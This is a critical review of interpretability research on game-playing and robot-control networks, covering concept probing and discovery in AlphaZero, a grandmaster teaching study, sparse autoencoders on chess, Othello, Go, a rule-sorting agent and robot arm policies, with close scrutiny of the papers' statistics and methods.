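Many concepts could be predicted well from the trained network, but usually only poorly from the raw input or from the network with its initial random weights. Many became predictable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Predictions improved over roughly the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's expected result from the difference between the players' counts of each kind of piece. The weights settled close to the conventional piece values, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. This agreement doesn't favour a human notion of similarity over a task-based one, because a queen is more useful than a pawn whoever is playing, and both people and programs will learn this when they learn to win.

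Concepts that people use but AlphaZero doesn't need are more informative. Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rates combinations of pieces, could be predicted from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before its outputs. The score also added almost nothing to predictions of the expected result. The network seems to lose a human distinction that its evaluation doesn't use, which is what we would expect if the later layers are shaped by the task.

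Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". But the lower accuracy shows only that known concepts are harder to read from those layers, not what has replaced them.

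Probing starts from labels, so it can't show which groups an unsupervised method would find. McGrath and colleagues took a first step towards unsupervised discovery by applying non-negative matrix factorisation to AlphaZero's activations, much as CRAFT does for image classifiers. People could interpret several of the factors, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. Like ACE's incoherent clusters, these could be useful abstractions that humans have no name for, or artefacts of the method.

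Separate training runs of AlphaZero also differ. Many experts consider a pawn move to a6 and a knight move to f6 equally good replies to the Ruy Lopez. In two of four runs, the trained network gave the pawn move a probability of 86% to 89%, and in the other two it gave the knight move 89% to 93%. If the replies are equally good, all four networks could assign the position a similar value and still group it with different positions, depending on which move each network gives the higher probability.

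### From lines of play to concept vectors

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched without labels for concepts that people don't have. They wanted concepts that explain a plan, so they studied sequences of moves instead of single positions. They started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

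For each position, the search procedure supplies the line of play that AlphaZero likes best and several lines that it considers worse. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activations after t moves of the best line, and zₜ⁻ the activations at the same point in a worse one. The method looks for the vector v that minimises

‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t,

where ‖v‖₁ is the L1 penalty that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also use, which keeps most of v's entries at zero. For plans whose point is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as printed, so the actual calculation must require some margin between the two sides.

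Suppose the margin is 1 and the network has only two activations. After one move they are (2, 1) in the best line and (1, 1) in the worse one, and after two moves they are (3, 0) and (1, 2). The smallest vector that scores the best line at least 1 higher both times is (1, 0), which gives scores of 2 and 1 after one move and 3 and 1 after two. The method therefore explains the plan by the first activation alone, although the second also differs between the lines after two moves.

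Schut and colleagues calculated a separate vector for each plan, in layers with 16,384 activations. A line of play supplies far fewer conditions than that, so some vector will almost always satisfy them, even if no single idea lies behind the plan. Finding such a vector is therefore no evidence of a concept, and the evidence must come from how they selected the vectors afterwards.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

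The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues collected positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's best line from a worse one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version's moves on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of this earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

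In the paper's examples, the copy that trained on a concept's positions learned that concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, it reached a level that took ordinary self-play between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps. But it also improved more on random positions than the copy that had trained on them. The selected positions were therefore partly better training data for chess in general, so its faster learning doesn't prove that they share one distinct idea.

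This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. The second filter kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Schut and colleagues passed positions from both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions of the activations in each set, uᵢᵃ for AlphaZero's games and uᵢʰ for those of human grandmasters. A vector's novelty score is

min ‖v − Σβᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σγᵢuᵢᵃ‖²,

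where each sum runs over the first k directions and each minimum is over the weights β or γ. A positive score means that directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild v more accurately. They kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1% of those that remained. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The score measures only indirectly whether an idea is new to people. Both sets of directions describe AlphaZero's activations, so the comparison is about how this network represents the positions grandmasters reach. Grandmasters may also know ideas they rarely get to play. The candidates came from AlphaZero's games, which probably made them fit those games better. Vectors calculated the same way from human games would show how large that advantage is.

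The two filters also make it impossible to estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts are human. The second filter deliberately removes familiar concepts, and the rejected vectors can't be counted as human because many of the candidates may have applied to only a single position.

As separate evidence of new knowledge, Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions in the activations, which they treat as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. At one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and those from human games spanned 7,857. The totals differ by only about 5%, but they don't measure how much the two sets of directions overlap.

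### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, to test whether people could learn the surviving concepts. Each received three or four concepts, different from those of the other players. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

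| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero.

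These figures can't all be right. The changes are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11, with eight gains, three zeros and two losses. Even if the gains and losses are as even as possible, the standard error is about 0.32, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported figure would imply.

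The study also has no control for practice among the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues used a copy trained on random positions as a control for the student networks, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Grandmasters who did so might have improved as well, just by learning to consider quieter or stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. They assigned puzzles randomly to the first and last tests, but with only four per concept, one set could easily have been harder than the other. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

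Even a well-controlled improvement would show that experts can learn a concept, not that they already had it. The scores before the lesson are better evidence of whether they had it. At that stage, the players chose AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles, though they may sometimes have chosen it for reasons other than the concept.

The test also doesn't show whether the players would group the positions as the vector does. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or asked them to sort the puzzles. Schut and colleagues discuss two puzzles from one concept in detail, and concede that it may not be immediately clear what they have in common. An intruder test, with several puzzles from one concept and one from another, would have compared the vector's grouping with human judgments of similarity more directly.

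One of the two puzzles does show that AlphaZero can give opposite values to positions that look nearly identical. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn move to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The resulting positions differ by a single pawn move. But in the line that follows, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better off if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't. The red and blue corridors are the reverse case, since they look different but have the same values.

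Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, adapted the comparison of good and bad lines for use with SAEs and applied it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The method reserves some features for whatever distinguishes a better line from a worse one. A classifier using only these features reached an F₁ of 0.57 at telling them apart, compared with 0.54 for the features meant to describe what the lines share. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds were equally common, so the reserved features contained little information about which line was better. Poupart found features that seemed to represent rook threats and piece safety, but chose these examples by hand.

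### Recovering the board from a list of moves

For some game-playing networks, researchers can check features against exact facts. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small transformers, one for chess and one for Othello. Both networks learned to predict the next move in a written list of moves, not to win. The chess network learned from 16 million human games, and the Othello network from 20 million games of random legal moves.

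The networks receive games as lists of moves, without the board, but they must track the position to predict legal moves. The chess openings "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" and "1. Nf3 e5 2. e4" lead to the same position, so the same replies are legal after both. Features that respond to the position, however the players reached it, are therefore a task-relevant abstraction of the text.

Karvonen and colleagues listed every fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3", which gives 768 facts for chess and 128 for Othello. Their coverage score is the F₁ of the best feature for each fact, averaged over all facts. For their reconstruction score, they took every feature that is right about some fact at least 95% of the time, filled in the board from the active ones, and compared the result with the actual board. They also trained linear probes with the correct labels.

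| | Chess coverage | Othello coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The trained and random networks differ greatly on reconstruction, whereas the SAEs that Heap and colleagues compared on language models with a fuzzing test did not. This is probably because a random network can preserve which moves are in the list, but working out the board requires applying the rules of the game to the whole list. A feature for a single written move can be described well, but it seldom determines where the pieces are now.

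Coverage is a weaker measure, especially for Othello. Over a full game, discs of one colour occupy about 27% of the squares on average. A feature that was always active would therefore have a precision of about 0.27 and a recall of 1, giving an F₁ of roughly 0.4, not far below the trained network's 0.52. A single feature often matches a fact about the board poorly because it covers only some of the positions where that fact is true, such as one common arrangement that includes a knight on f3, but combining many narrow features recovers most of the board.

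Chess players recognise a knight on f3, and the network also needs that information to play, so these results alone can't separate human concepts from task-relevant ones. The interpretable features usually followed whose turn it was, representing "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned". This points towards the task, because positions with the colours reversed look different but pose the same problem to the player to move. But players also think in terms of "my king", so this grouping is familiar to people too.

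Many other features grouped inputs by surface properties, such as the presence of certain tokens. The two scores measure how many of the researchers' chosen facts the SAE represents, not how many of its features match a fact anyone would choose, so they don't count these features.

### Clusters that determine moves

Finding human concepts in an agent's activations doesn't show that the agent's choices depend on them. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) tried to connect clusters of activations with actions in three agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. Two agents had learned by trial and error with different algorithms, and the third by imitating the Go program GnuGo. Pravetz used k-means to sort each agent's activations into 64 clusters, then trained a new policy to choose moves given only the number of the current board's cluster.

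When Pravetz replaced the cluster number with another, the chosen move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Pravetz concludes that the concepts directly drive the agent's behaviour. But the new policy has no other information about the board, so its choices could hardly depend on anything else. The percentage measures how often two clusters lead to different moves. The original agent's choices depend on the full activations, and this test doesn't show that it relied on these clusters.

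The new policies still won, but on this board and against this opponent, a high win rate is almost no evidence that the clusters contain any strategic knowledge. With the clusters of the strongest trial-and-error agent, the policy beat GnuGo 99.1% of the time, about as often as the original agent. But Pravetz also tested a policy that treated all positions as one cluster, and so preferred the same move whatever the board looked like, and it won 97.2% of its games. The policy based on the imitating agent's clusters won 98%, even though every position in actual play fell into a single cluster.

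This also weakens the paper's main result, that agents can share concepts. Pravetz matched the clusters of two agents by the similarity of their centres and transferred the policy from one to the other without further training. The trial-and-error agent's policy won 69.5% of its games this way, compared with 9.2% when clusters with the same number were paired. But the numbering is arbitrary, so 9.2% is the result of one bad matching. Random matchings won 48.4% on average, ranging from 0% to 96%, and their average did not differ statistically significantly from the proposed method's. The matched centres were also barely similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02.

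The clusters also depend on the random seed. Three runs of k-means on the same activations had an adjusted Rand index of 0.21, where 1 means identical clusterings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The boundaries between clusters are therefore largely artefacts of the method. Pravetz's policy has to treat all boards in a cluster alike, so its groups necessarily follow actions. The tests don't measure whether a Go player would group the same boards together.

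### A task with a known rule

In a simpler task, researchers can specify the right abstraction in advance. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sorts objects into four buckets according to one of two rules. Under the first rule, circles go into bucket 0, stars into 1, squares into 2 and triangles into 3. Under the second, circles go into bucket 1, stars into 3, squares into 0 and triangles into 2. The agent isn't told which rule applies, but after each move it learns whether the move was accepted.

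The objects also differ in colour and position, but neither affects which bucket is correct, so a red circle and a blue circle should be treated the same way. The two rules disagree about every shape, so one accepted or rejected move reveals which rule applies, and the right action for the same board can differ before and after that move. A good abstraction for this task therefore has to ignore colour and include what earlier moves revealed about the rule, which isn't visible on the board.

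Some features of an SAE trained on the agent's activations fit this description. One fired at the beginning of a game when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. Another fired when the agent put a square in bucket 2, which consistently succeeded. Tan and colleagues interpret the first as a test of one possible rule. A group defined by appearance would probably not depend on whether the agent had already received feedback.

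They also collected, for each shape and bucket, all features that correctly indicated it at least 80% of the time they were active. At least one of these features was active in 78.5% of the decisions that involved a given shape and in all those that involved a given bucket. However, the combined features for a bucket were correct only 51% of the time, because their separate errors add up. If the agent used the four buckets equally often, at least one of each bucket's features would be active in about half of all decisions.

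This study can't show that an unsupervised method would have found the same groups, because Tan and colleagues trained the SAE to predict the agent's preferences among actions as well as to reconstruct its activations. This biases its features towards actions. They report scores for shapes and buckets but not for colours. If colour features were just as easy to find, the agent would be representing much of what it sees, not only what the rule requires.

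### Features that move a robot's arm

The same question arises with robots, where appearance varies much more. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They fixed a list of concepts before looking at any activations. Some describe the state of the world, such as "the bowl is grasped", and others the next action, such as "the gripper is about to close".

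A feature received a name from this list if the concept was true nearly every time the feature fired and the feature fired often enough when the concept was true. The name counted only if it also held in new episodes with a precision of at least 0.9. For OpenVLA, one of the three networks, some names held even on a task not used to train the SAE or choose the names. The same procedure found no names for an untrained copy of OpenVLA, for its individual neurons or for random directions, so in this case training clearly produced the features that match human descriptions.

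The named features are weak evidence about the unnamed ones. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study by Swann and colleagues, which found that most SAE features in such networks fire only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in two hundred were. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how the earlier study built its SAEs and chose names. Their own SAEs treat each part of the image, instruction and action separately, whereas the earlier ones averaged all the parts of a frame. But both findings could be correct. Some features may track states and actions while many others track the appearance of particular scenes, and a search for features that fit a list of names would find only the first kind.

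To test whether the named features affect behaviour, Ahmed and colleagues held one at a high value while a simulated robot was moving. In OpenVLA, the robot moved as the feature's name predicted for twelve of fourteen movements. The share of its steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while using random directions in place of the features had little effect. These features therefore both track and influence the robot's actions, and people can describe them in ordinary words.

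In a second network, π0.5, the features moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. When the feature named for movement in one direction was held high, the arm moved that way in 6% of steps, compared with 36% normally and 48% when random features were held high. Directions from probes trained on labelled data pointed the wrong way too, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. The name correctly describes when the feature is active, but using it to steer the robot would move the arm the wrong way.
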